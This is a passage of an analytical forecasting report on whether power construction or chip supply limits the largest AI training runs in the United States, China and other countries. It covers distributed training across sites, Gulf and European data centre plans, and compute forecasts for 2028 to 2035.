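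If 1 GW is the site's total power, about 770 MW would be left for computers, enough for around 430,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. Those chips would provide only about 210,000 H100e, less than a fifth of what Colossus 2 has now. Inner Mongolia can probably supply the gigawatt by 2028, but to use it all DeepSeek would need more 950DTs than the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make for all its customers in 2026.

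## Does the power have to be at one site or in one country?

Comparisons of Chinese and American power supply usually assume that a training run needs all its electricity at one site, like the gigawatt that DeepSeek wants at Ulanqab. If developers can split a run between distant sites, they can use many smaller power supplies instead, some of which can be abroad.

### What distant sites have to exchange

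Training adjusts the numbers that make up a model, called parameters. At each step the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust each parameter. This list of adjustments is the gradient. The simplest way to split a run across sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes its share of the batch and calculates its own gradient. The sites then combine their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

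Each batch therefore requires one exchange, which takes roughly

exchange time = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth + delay.

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and delay is the time a signal spends travelling. Signals in optical fibre take about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so crossing a 4,800 km network adds only 24 milliseconds. Providing enough bandwidth is much harder than keeping delay low. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of a model with 72 trillion parameters is about 1.15 million gigabits. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 32 hours to send it once.

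### Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a 10 GW training run that uses spare capacity at existing gas plants in the eastern United States. Its introduction mentions about a dozen sites, but the calculations use 23, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre would connect them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, equivalent to 9 million H100s. In 100 days they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

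Epoch AI assumed that the whole run would be pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, because later stages are easier to split between sites. The model would read 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in batches of 1.1 billion, which works out to 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites would have to exchange the data for each update in about a quarter of a second. A link of 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites would take about 0.22 seconds, including the network delay.

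That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the fibre would cost only about $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the chips would cost another $150 billion.

The result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published research. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. Batches that small would take only 0.27 seconds each in Epoch AI's run, so the exchanges would take almost as long as the computing. But useful batch size seems to grow with roughly the square root of the training data, and Epoch AI's run has 135 times as much data as V3. Scaling DeepSeek's figure to match gives about 730 million tokens, and the exchanges would then add about 7% to the run instead of 5%.

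The power supply is a weaker part of the design. The spare capacity of the 23 plants adds up to 10.03 GW, so losing any one of them would leave the run short. Many of them are idle most of the year because the grid needs them only at peak times, when the data centres would have to use less power. Epoch AI itself doubts that these particular plants could supply so much power, and offers the list only as evidence that such power exists.

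Epoch AI concluded that splitting a training run across sites is feasible but that companies will build larger single sites first. A single campus is easier to run, has fewer links that can fail and needs no permits for fibre across several states. A future training method might also need more communication than long links can carry. Splitting becomes attractive when no single site can get enough power. Requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months, utilities hesitate to build for one customer that might go bankrupt, and the largest American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects clusters above 10 GW to consist of several sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

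When Epoch AI wrote this, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Colossus 2 now has about 1.3 GW of its own generating capacity, so companies can probably keep building single sites for somewhat longer than Epoch AI expected.

### Sending less data

Companies can lay less fibre by making the sites communicate less. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, then sends only the total change in its parameters. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that researchers have done this with only a small loss of quality.

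The copies of the model diverge while the sites train separately, and they diverge more with more sites. Going from one group of chips to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that relationship holds, using 23 sites would be equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.8. For a cluster worth about $240 billion, spending $410 million on fibre would be much cheaper than losing almost half the useful compute.

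Developers can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later exchange. They can also send the model in pieces while the chips keep working, which avoids much of the remaining wait. One combination of DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers and sending in pieces cut bandwidth needs about 100-fold.

Google has run the most advanced public tests. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centres can provide. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventionally trained models. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

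The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), describes a central program that coordinates the groups so that none has to wait for the others. The program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back an updated version. If one group breaks down, the others carry on. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for the best conventional method. However, the paper compares the quality of models only up to 9 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is about 80 times the size of the one Google trained across four regions. The method did better as models grew in the paper's tests, but those tests covered only a narrow range of sizes.

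Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to split across sites. The machines that produce the attempts can use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so a slow connection hardly matters. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines this way for its INTELLECT-2 model. Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, so a smaller share has to run on closely connected chips.

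### What developers have done so far

Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in two data centres about 1,000 km apart and kept more than 96% of the speed it got at one site. This shows that the distance is manageable, at least for a training run that needs only a few megawatts.

Google trained Gemini across several sites, according to the engineering notes *multicluster training*. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 24 km from each other, and a fourth about 80 km away. Linking sites this close together is much easier than linking regions, and it still lets a company draw power from several substations.

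Meta still trains its best models in one place. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) write in *Inside Prometheus* that the first phase of Prometheus, Meta's Ohio site, trained the company's Muse models. The site has hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, joined by miles of fibre into a single machine, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million chips. This fits Epoch AI's forecast that large single sites would come first.

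But power shortages have begun to change the plans. Microsoft wants to train models across its Fairwater data centres, which are in several regions. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported in November that clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators were outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link regions.

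A country can therefore host a 10 GW training run with perhaps twenty 500 MW sites connected by good fibre, rather than delivering all the power to one place. This weakens the argument that China has an advantage because only its long-distance lines can bring enough power to a single campus. It doesn't weaken the argument about total supply, because the twenty sites together use as much electricity as one 10 GW site.

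China could use the same methods, but linking sites wouldn't give it more chips. Horinger and VNET's campus at Ulanqab have about 204,000 H100e between them, so even if they worked together without any loss, they would have less than a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### How large is 30 GW for a national grid?

The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its November newsletter that year put a load of that size at about 5% of average electricity demand in the United States, 2.5% in China and 90% in Britain (Epoch AI, 2025). The American share is closer to 6% when measured against 2025 generation. The table adds three other countries, using approximate annual electricity use of 600 TWh in South Korea, 450 TWh in France and 175 TWh in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

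The last column comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper that estimates how long a major developer takes to go from project approval to running chips. The estimates don't include the earlier search for land and permits.

| Country | Average load (GW) | 30 GW as a share of it | Months to first operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 1,200 | 2.5% | no estimate |
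| United States | 500–600 | 5–6% | 24 |
| South Korea | about 68 | about 45% | 40 |
| France | about 51 | about 60% | 24–36 |
| United Kingdom | about 33 | 90% | 34 |
| United Arab Emirates | about 20 | about 150% | 22 |

Only China and the United States could absorb 30 GW without rebuilding their power systems, but a single training run needs much less. EPRI expects the largest run of 2028 to draw 1 to 2 GW, or 2 to 4% of France's average load. Several middle-sized countries could host a run like that, though none could host a large share of the world's AI computing.

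### The Gulf states

The UAE has the most ambitious plan outside the United States and China. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a 1 GW part of it, called Stargate UAE, using Nvidia chips. The partners expected the first 200 MW in 2026. At full load, the campus would use about 44 TWh a year, a quarter of the country's present consumption and slightly more than its four nuclear reactors at Barakah produce. The UAE would have to build a lot of new generating capacity for the campus, though it has gas, sunshine and money.

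Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, also depends on American partners. It announced a 500 MW data centre with xAI in November 2025. That month the American government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. Each allocation comes to almost 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Horinger has. Because these sales need American approval, Washington still decides how fast the Gulf sites can grow.

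The 2026 war with Iran has made these plans riskier. It disrupted the UAE's ports at Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. Before they allowed for the war, the UAE ranked first and the United States second. They then tried two war scenarios:

- A short war delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10% and adds insurance of 0.5% of capital spending a year. The UAE site is then worth about 1.7% less than the American one.
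- A long war delays construction by a year, raises building costs by 20% and adds insurance of 1% a year. The UAE falls to sixth place, about 7.8% behind the United States.

The assumed losses may be too low. The paper also cites an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf had risen to 5% of the insured value. If developers had to pay that rate every year on the full value of their chips, the cost would be five to ten times what the scenarios assume. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the global expansion of computing, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

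### France and South Korea

France has power to spare because its reactors, most of them decades old, produce more than the country uses. Its net exports reached a record 89 TWh in 2024, an average of 10 GW, or ten times the load of a 1 GW site. But the surplus shrinks on cold evenings, when French homes need electric heating, and in 2022 France had to import power because many reactors were shut for repairs.

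Companies have announced at least 2.4 GW of AI sites in France. Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Britain, agreed with the French government in February 2025 to build a 1 GW site. A few months later, the Emirati fund MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral announced a 1.4 GW campus near Paris, due to begin operating in 2028. The Paris campus would use American chips and could train French models. The war could delay it too, because part of its money comes from Abu Dhabi. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt projects to match, at most, what the leading companies built years earlier. They also found that Europe's major AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

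In South Korea, a data centre beside the east-coast power plants could use the output that the transmission lines can't carry, but most developers want to be near Seoul. Amazon and the SK group announced a 100 MW AI data centre in the southern city of Ulsan in 2025. In October that year, Nvidia agreed to supply about 260,000 chips to the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. If each chip matches an Nvidia GB200 chip, they amount to about 650,000 H100e and need roughly 550 MW of IT power. But no buyer would get more than about a quarter of them, so none could do the world's largest training run alone. The chips would mostly serve Korean companies and their models.

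### Does American computing abroad count as American?

Stargate UAE would use Emirati electricity and American chips, and American companies would operate at least its first gigawatt. Whether it counts as American depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of which developer can do the largest training run should assign the capacity to the developer that can decide to use it, here OpenAI. A forecast of how much a country's power supply limits its developers should leave the site out of the American total and treat it as a way for American developers to get around the power shortage at home.

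A company has less control over a site abroad than over one at home. The host government controls the grid and the land, and can ask for a share of the computing. The American government can block deliveries of new chips to the site. A site within range of Iranian drones is also more likely to go offline during a training run. Forecasters should expect somewhat less training compute from a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi than from a gigawatt in Texas, even when the same company runs both.

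Forecasters also shouldn't simply add Gulf and American capacity together. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 km from Virginia, so a signal would take about 110 milliseconds to make the round trip. Epoch AI's design could just about tolerate that delay, but it would also need the bandwidth of 30 MAREA cables over the whole distance. For now, a Gulf site could do reinforcement learning for a model trained in America, or train a smaller model of its own, but it could hardly join a single large pre-training run.

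The same rule applies to Chinese companies. If ByteDance and Tencent received all the H200s that their American licences allow, they would have about as much computing capacity as Horinger and Ulanqab combined, most of it outside mainland China. A forecast should count this capacity as Chinese, even though most of it would not depend on China's ability to build power plants.

Splitting training runs between sites changes where the computers are more than who owns them. Two compute governance researchers told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that there may be more data centres in future but that only around a dozen companies own them.

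### Where companies plan to build

The most detailed count of planned sites puts 73% of the world's identified AI capacity in 2030 in the United States. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) expect 48.5 GW worldwide, with 35.3 GW in the United States, 2.5 GW in China and 1.4 GW in the United Kingdom. The UK ranks third, so France, South Korea and each Gulf state would have at most 1.4 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of the world's high-performance AI computing at about 75% in 2025.

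Xie and her co-authors, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, collected more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence on 9,946 data centres and found firm proof of AI use at 181. They then trained a statistical model to recognise similar sites by features such as power capacity, rack density and liquid cooling. When a site had too little public information, they left it unresolved instead of assuming that it did no AI work. The total still excludes these sites, so a country whose companies publish little will appear to have little AI capacity.

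The Chinese figure is certainly too low as an estimate of what China will have. The chips that Huawei is making in 2026 alone would need 2.4 to 3.5 GW, including cooling. VNET's and DeepSeek's plans for Ulanqab would together need about 2 GW. The figure also implies that Chinese AI data centres will use only 15 TWh in 2030, about 3 to 5% of what outside forecasters expect all Chinese data centres to use.

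The American total of 35.3 GW could be too high or too low. Four large campuses account for 10.1 GW of it, and one of them, in Pennsylvania, has no publicly named operator. If developers cancelled two or three such projects, the total would drop by several gigawatts. But companies will announce more sites before 2030, and Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 30 to 80 GW by then.

If China's true figure for 2030 were 10 GW and the other figures were right, the American share of power would fall from 73% to 63%. The American share of computing capacity would be higher than 63%, because Chinese sites now need more than twice as much power per H100e as the best American ones.

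## How much should power construction shift a forecast, and for which years?

Most of the world's AI computing capacity will probably be in the United States in 2030, but companies spread their chips over many jobs, so this doesn't determine which country can do the largest training run. Forecasts should instead estimate the computing capacity that the leading developer in each country could put into a single run. Each million H100e performs about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 35% of theoretical speed.

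Power construction changes this capacity only if an American developer has chips it can't power, or if a Chinese developer has more chips than it could power in a country that expanded its electricity supply more slowly.

### What a power delay costs

Suppose a developer's computing capacity doubles every *d* months, and everything it is building opens *m* months late. At the planned date it then has

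share of planned capacity = 2^(−*m*/*d*).

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 83% |
| 6 months | 55% | 69% |
| 12 months | 30% | 47% |
| 24 months | 9% | 22% |

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. The sites now under construction imply a doubling time of roughly eleven months, because their power grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and the energy efficiency of chips by about 1.4. When growth is slower, a delay of the same length lowers the compute forecast by less.

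The formula assumes that every site slips by the same amount, but when only one site is late, another can take its place. Meta's Prometheus will pass 1 GW of facility power 8 to 14 months after the date Epoch AI projected in November 2025. On the seven-month trend, if all of Meta's sites were that late, the company would have 25 to 45% of the capacity it planned. The delay at Prometheus hardly affected the American record, because SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 passed a million H100e in June 2026.

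A developer can also start training on the cluster it already has. Suppose it planned a 100-day run on a new cluster that then opens six months late. If it waits, the run ends 183 days late. If it starts on the planned date on its existing cluster, which has 55% of the planned capacity, the run takes about 181 days and ends only 81 days late. A developer can't make up a very long delay this way, because few would let a run go on for more than about a year.

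### How far behind the largest Chinese sites are

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. Huawei's Horinger site reached 81,000 almost exactly two years later, on 18 August 2026, according to Epoch AI. If capacity doubles every seven months, a two-year lag means an elevenfold gap. The actual gap is somewhat larger, as Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

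Horinger is probably not the largest Chinese site. VNET's campus at Ulanqab has about 123,000 H100e. The record passed that level in February 2025, when Colossus 1 doubled to 200,000, so the lag at Ulanqab is at most 21 months.

Estimates of computing capacity at Chinese sites can change a lot. In June 2026, Epoch AI still listed Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre at 130,000 H100e from January, which would have put China less than a year behind the United States. By July, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) listed only 32,000 H100e, on 169 MW. Epoch AI thinks the site uses Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that does about 15% as much arithmetic as the H200. An estimate based on power alone would have given the site the same capacity as Horinger.

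Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer that American sanctions cut off from Nvidia, has finished a larger site of 1 GW and switched part of it on. The report relies on a single unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. At Horinger's efficiency, the full site would hold 340,000 to 400,000 H100e, around 40% of what Huawei will make in 2026, so most of the site is probably still empty.

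On present plans, China's lag will not shrink much. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in February 2028, three years after the American record passed that level. VNET plans to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, which would be about 20 months behind the American record if it can get the chips.

Chinese companies could be much closer to the frontier abroad. According to Epoch AI's June data, a campus at Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, had 280,000 H100e in January 2026 and was projected to reach 490,000 by October. An American campus first reached each of those sizes about seven months earlier. Epoch AI names no user for the Nusajaya campus, but ByteDance is known to rent a large cluster from Oracle in Johor. If a Chinese developer had the whole campus, it could do a far larger training run there than at any site in China, and that run would not depend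 on Chinese power construction.

American sites that have passed 1 GW were about three months late on average. Power shortages would erase a two-year Chinese lag only if they delayed every large American site by two years while Chinese sites stayed on schedule.

### The share of a country's compute in one run

The lag between sites understates what China could do if its government forced companies to pool their chips. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk counted every source it could find and estimated that China has 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, was almost the same.

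| Source of China's compute | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

The chips inside China come to about 1.8 million H100e, and VNET's campus has about 7% of them. The largest American site had 690,000 H100e at the end of March 2026, about 5% of the American share of all AI chips sold through 2025. Neither country concentrates much of its computing at one site, so the Chinese government would have a lot of room to concentrate more.

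CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that such concentration matters more than national totals, because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the best American one. CSIS thought China could already match runs on 100,000 chips and could probably follow American developers to clusters of 300,000 to 1 million. It expected the strategy to fail by 2030, once a single run needed millions of chips.

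The arithmetic supports CSIS's conclusion. AI Futures Project assumes that a single national project gets two thirds of China's computing capacity. Two thirds of the chips in China would be 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in June, and would need only about 2.5 GW of IT power at Horinger's efficiency.

Pooling these chips would be very hard. They come from about a dozen designers, run different software and belong to rival companies, and most already serve paying customers. The smuggled ones come without Nvidia's technical support, according to ChinaTalk. The public effort to pool computing is small so far. By CSIS's measure, the national computing network's target for 2025 equals about 75,000 H100s, spread over many sites. Another plan would put about 80,500 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips together in western China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers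 with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. If it succeeded, it would produce another site about the size of Horinger.

A reasonable range for the share of Chinese chips in one run is therefore a tenth to a third. A tenth is somewhat above today's 7%, and a third would need strong government pressure.

### A forecast for 2028, 2031 and 2035

For the leading American developer at the end of 2028, the limits set by chips, power and money are:

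- **Chips: 7 to 19 million H100e.** Companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. With about 50 million in 2027, the world would have around 190 million. The leading American developer might own 15 to 20% of them and use a quarter to a half of its share for one run.
- **Power: 4 to 7 million.** The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, or 2.9 GW if Microsoft links it to its Atlanta site. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips made in 2027 and 2028 will need 0.4 to 0.6 kW per H100e.
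- **Money: 6 to 9 million.** The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Split among five companies, that is about $134 billion each, enough for 3.5 GW at Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per GW.

Power sets the limit at 4 to 7 million H100e. This probably overstates the effect of power, because Microsoft may have other reasons for not planning a larger site.

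Chip supply, rather than power, limits AI training compute in China. If Chinese companies keep making 1.1 million H100e a year and smugglers bring in another 300,000 a year, China's stock will grow from 1.8 million to about 6 million by the end of 2028. Given the uncertainty, the total could be 4 to 9 million, and a developer with a tenth to a third of it would have 0.4 to 3 million. Running 3 million would take about 8 GW, including cooling, and China should have at least 100 GW to spare.

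China's planned spending roughly matches its supply of chips. Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion on AI data centres over five years, Tom's Hardware reports. At Horinger's cost of about $79,000 per H100e, that would buy about 750,000 H100e a year, slightly less than Huawei now produces.

By the end of 2031, no single input clearly limits the American developer. If Nvidia only repeated its 2028 output each year from 2029 to 2031, chip supply would allow 18 to 49 million H100e. A site with 5 to 13 GW, close to EPRI's range for 2030, could power 17 to 65 million at 0.2 to 0.3 kW each. Spending one to three times a company's present annual budget on one cluster would allow 12 to 53 million. Some companies are already planning private power on this scale, including Amazon, which is developing a Texas site with its own 7.65 GW gas plant, according to Li.

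How much AI compute China has in 2031 depends almost entirely on its memory makers. If Chinese output rises only to about 4 million H100e a year, the country will have around 15 million. If output follows Epoch AI's optimistic case, with 12 to 18 million made in 2030 alone, it will have close to 50 million. At Horinger's efficiency, 50 million would need well over 100 GW, including cooling. That is more than the lower estimates of China's spare capacity, so at the top of this range Chinese developers would need the country's fast power construction.

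| By the end of | American run (million H100e) | American limit | Chinese run (million H100e) | Chinese limit | Chinese run relative to American | Effect of American power shortage on that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4–7 | power | 0.4–3 | chips | about a fifth | × 1.0–1.4 |
| 2031 | 12–49 | none clearly | 1.5–17 | chips | about a fifth | × 1.0–1.4 |
| 2035 | too uncertain | power, probably slightly | too uncertain | chips, or power if chips become plentiful | a tenth to equal | × 1.1–3 |

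The ratios compare the geometric mean of each range. The last column gives the factor by which an American power shortage raises the ratio, and the ratios shown already include this factor. In 2028, for example, the next limit after power is money. Without the power limit, the American run would be up to 1.4 times as large, and the Chinese run would be correspondingly smaller relative to it.

If China kept using 7% of its chips in one run, its run in 2028 would be about 0.4 million H100e, a thirteenth the size of the American run. That share therefore matters more to the 2028 forecast than any plausible American power delay. China's construction speed doesn't affect that forecast, which would stay the same even if China built power plants at half its present rate from now on.

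Two forecasts by the research firm BloombergNEF help show how much power will matter in the United States by 2030. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) predicts 118 GW of American data centres in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, based on the sites it expects developers to build. Utility Dive reports that a second forecast, based on expected deliveries of AI chips, reaches 207 GW by 2033 and differs from the first by 42 GW in 2030. The chip-based figure for 2030 is presumably the higher one, about 160 GW. Sites would then be ready for only three quarters of the chips. Dividing 160 by 118 gives the factor of 1.4 for 2031. The leading developer would probably lose less than the average one, because it can outbid others for power.

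Even a record pace of grid connections every year would leave a shortage of 19 GW in 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. That is about a tenth of demand, and it already allows for gas plants at the data centres, as 卜 reports in *AI数据中心电力需求激增，美国2035年或消耗全国20%用电量*. But BloombergNEF has raised its forecast of 2035 demand from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 194 GW now, and the shortage could be much larger if demand keeps exceeding its forecasts.

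### What other forecasts assume about power

*Why America Wins* forecasts a modest American lead, with the American project holding 15 to 20% of the world's computing capacity and the Chinese project 10%. It assumes that electricity will not be a big obstacle by 2027 or 2028. World capacity grows about 2.5 times a year, so a six-month delay to all the American project's sites would leave it with 63% of its planned capacity, or 9 to 13% of the world total, about equal to the Chinese project. A year's delay would put the Chinese project ahead.

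This result depends on the forecast's generous assumption that China pools two thirds of its computing. If China pooled only one third, its project would have 5% of the world total, and the American project, with 6 to 8%, would still lead after a year's delay. Under the forecast, China would start pooling in 2026 and nearly finish in 2027, but by late 2026 it had not begun on anything like this scale.

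CSIS compares the countries by number of chips and doesn't treat power as a limit for either. It estimates that the United States had 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million, about a third as many. The count overstates China's training capacity, because about 1.9 million of China's chips are H20s and a related model, which are much weaker at training. Measured in H100 equivalents, China had less than a fifth of the American total. A power shortage would affect CSIS's argument by postponing the date when one training run needs millions of chips. If every large American cluster opened a year late, China would have one more year in which pooling chips could work.

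Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, judge that China's largest advantage is in power. They estimate that by 2030 China could supply 280 GW of data centres with electricity costing no more than $80 per megawatt-hour, more than twice the capacity the United States could supply at that price. Most of the electricity would come from coal plants that now run less than half the time. Because Chinese chips are less efficient, the 280 GW would provide about as much compute as 110 GW of data centres with Nvidia chips.

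Goujon and colleagues conclude that China could theoretically match American computing capacity in 2030, but that its chip production will prevent this. Filling 110 GW of data centres would take roughly 100 million H100e, about six to eight times what Huawei would make in 2030 in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Even if China had only half the power they estimate, it would have enough for about 50 million H100e, so their conclusion would hold unless Chinese chip output grew many times faster than Epoch AI expects.

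The investment firm Bernstein gives power the largest effect. AllMind AI's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, a short summary of Bernstein's forecast, puts current AI computing capacity at about 5 zettaFLOPS (5 × 10²¹ operations a second) in China and 35 in the United States. If these are 8-bit operations, the totals equal about 2.5 million and 18 million H100e, close to the figures from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI. Bernstein expects China to match American capacity by 2035, or to have more than three times as much if the United States remains short of power.

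To match American capacity by 2035, China's would have to grow about a quarter faster every year for nine years. That is possible if Chinese factories solve their memory and lithography problems in the early 2030s. But if China built the same amount in both of Bernstein's cases, the threefold lead would also require the power shortage to remove two thirds of American capacity. BloombergNEF's shortage would remove a tenth, giving China a lead of 1.1 times.

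Political claims about an "electron gap" assume, as Bernstein's stronger case does, that China has the chips to use the power, though they usually don't say so. Yew and Wen report that OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its lead in AI while the gap persists. Elon Musk has predicted that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. Besides leaving out the assumption about chips, OpenAI and Musk both need permits for power plants and would gain if the government issued them faster.

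### How the date of decisive AI changes the answer

Forecasters usually care about the largest training run because they expect AI to pass some important threshold, such as doing AI research better than people. Power construction matters to them only if it affects training runs before or around the time AI passes that threshold.

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The training runs that matter in 2027 will use sites already under construction. A gas plant ordered today or a power line that China approves this year would open too late for them. On that timeline, China's advantage in power construction should change a forecast very little.

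*Why America Wins* also argues that later dates favour China. It forecasts that China will make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls badly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. China's power would become valuable at about the time its chips became plentiful.

How much a power shortage should shift a forecast depends on when the decisive run happens. Suppose an American shortage raises the Chinese run relative to the American one by a factor of 1.1 in 2027–28, 1.2 in 2029–31 and 1.8 in 2032–35. The first factor is low because only Prometheus clearly had to wait for power. The second allows for leading developers outbidding others, and the third is roughly the geometric mean of BloombergNEF's 1.1 and Bernstein's 3. A forecaster then multiplies each factor by the chance that the decisive run happens in that period.

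| Chance that the decisive run comes in | Early timeline | Late timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 70% | 20% |
| 2029–31 | 20% | 30% |
| 2032–35 | 10% | 50% |
| Average factor for power | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Power should raise the estimated size of the Chinese run relative to the American one by about a fifth on the early timeline and by about half on the late timeline. Neither increase alone would make the two runs equal if the Chinese run were otherwise a fifth the size of the American one. The late timeline also makes it much more likely that Chinese chips will have caught up, which matters more than the power factor.

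A good objection to stopping the forecast at the threshold is that computing capacity would still matter afterward. If AI can do research, developers will want to run as many copies of it as they can, and the country with more computing capacity could pull ahead even if it reached the threshold second. The AI Futures Project itself expects computing capacity to limit AI research even when there are many capable AI researchers. Power built after 2027 would then matter on early timelines too, but through each country's total computing capacity rather than the size of its largest training run. China's total would still depend on chips for several years.

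### Mistakes to avoid

- **Counting nameplate capacity.** Bernstein's case for China cites annual power additions of more than 500 GW. A model that used this figure instead of the new plants' steady output would exaggerate what data centres can draw by more than four times.
- **Adding a bonus for power while chips are the limit.** A forecaster who raises the Chinese estimate for 2028 by even 20% because of power construction is assuming that China has chips waiting for electricity.
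- **Applying nuclear delays to gas.** A forecast that stretched gas plants, which take two to four years, to Vogtle's ten-year schedule would push most of the American plants ordered in 2025 beyond 2031.
- **Counting a delay twice.** The seven-month trend comes from the dates when buildings actually opened, so it already includes past delays. Epoch AI has likewise moved its date for Fairwater Wisconsin back by about eight months. Subtracting another delay from either would count the same problem again.

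Adding overlapping delays together is a less obvious form of the last mistake. If a site's power is six months late and its chips are four months late, the site opens six months late. Adding the two would give ten months and, on the seven-month trend, reduce the estimated capacity from 55% of plan to 37%. A forecaster should use the longer delay unless one delay can begin only after the other ends, as when workers can't install chips until the power is on.

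### Evidence that should change the forecast

Some developments would justify giving power construction more weight:

- **Chinese memory production grows faster than expected.** If CXMT, China's largest memory maker, reached the output that SemiAnalysis expects at the end of 2028 a year early, the Chinese estimate for 2031 should move towards the top of its range, where power begins to matter.
- **Chinese sites fill up and wait for electricity.** If satellite images and company reports began to show full halls and late substations instead of empty racks, the limit would have moved from chips to power.
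- **American chips sit in storage for more than six months.** Reports like Microsoft's in 2025 from several companies at once would suggest that the factor of 1.4 for 2028 is too low.
- **The chip-based and site-based forecasts of American demand move further apart.** The gap of 42 GW in 2030 is the clearest published measure of how much power and sites may hold back American chips.

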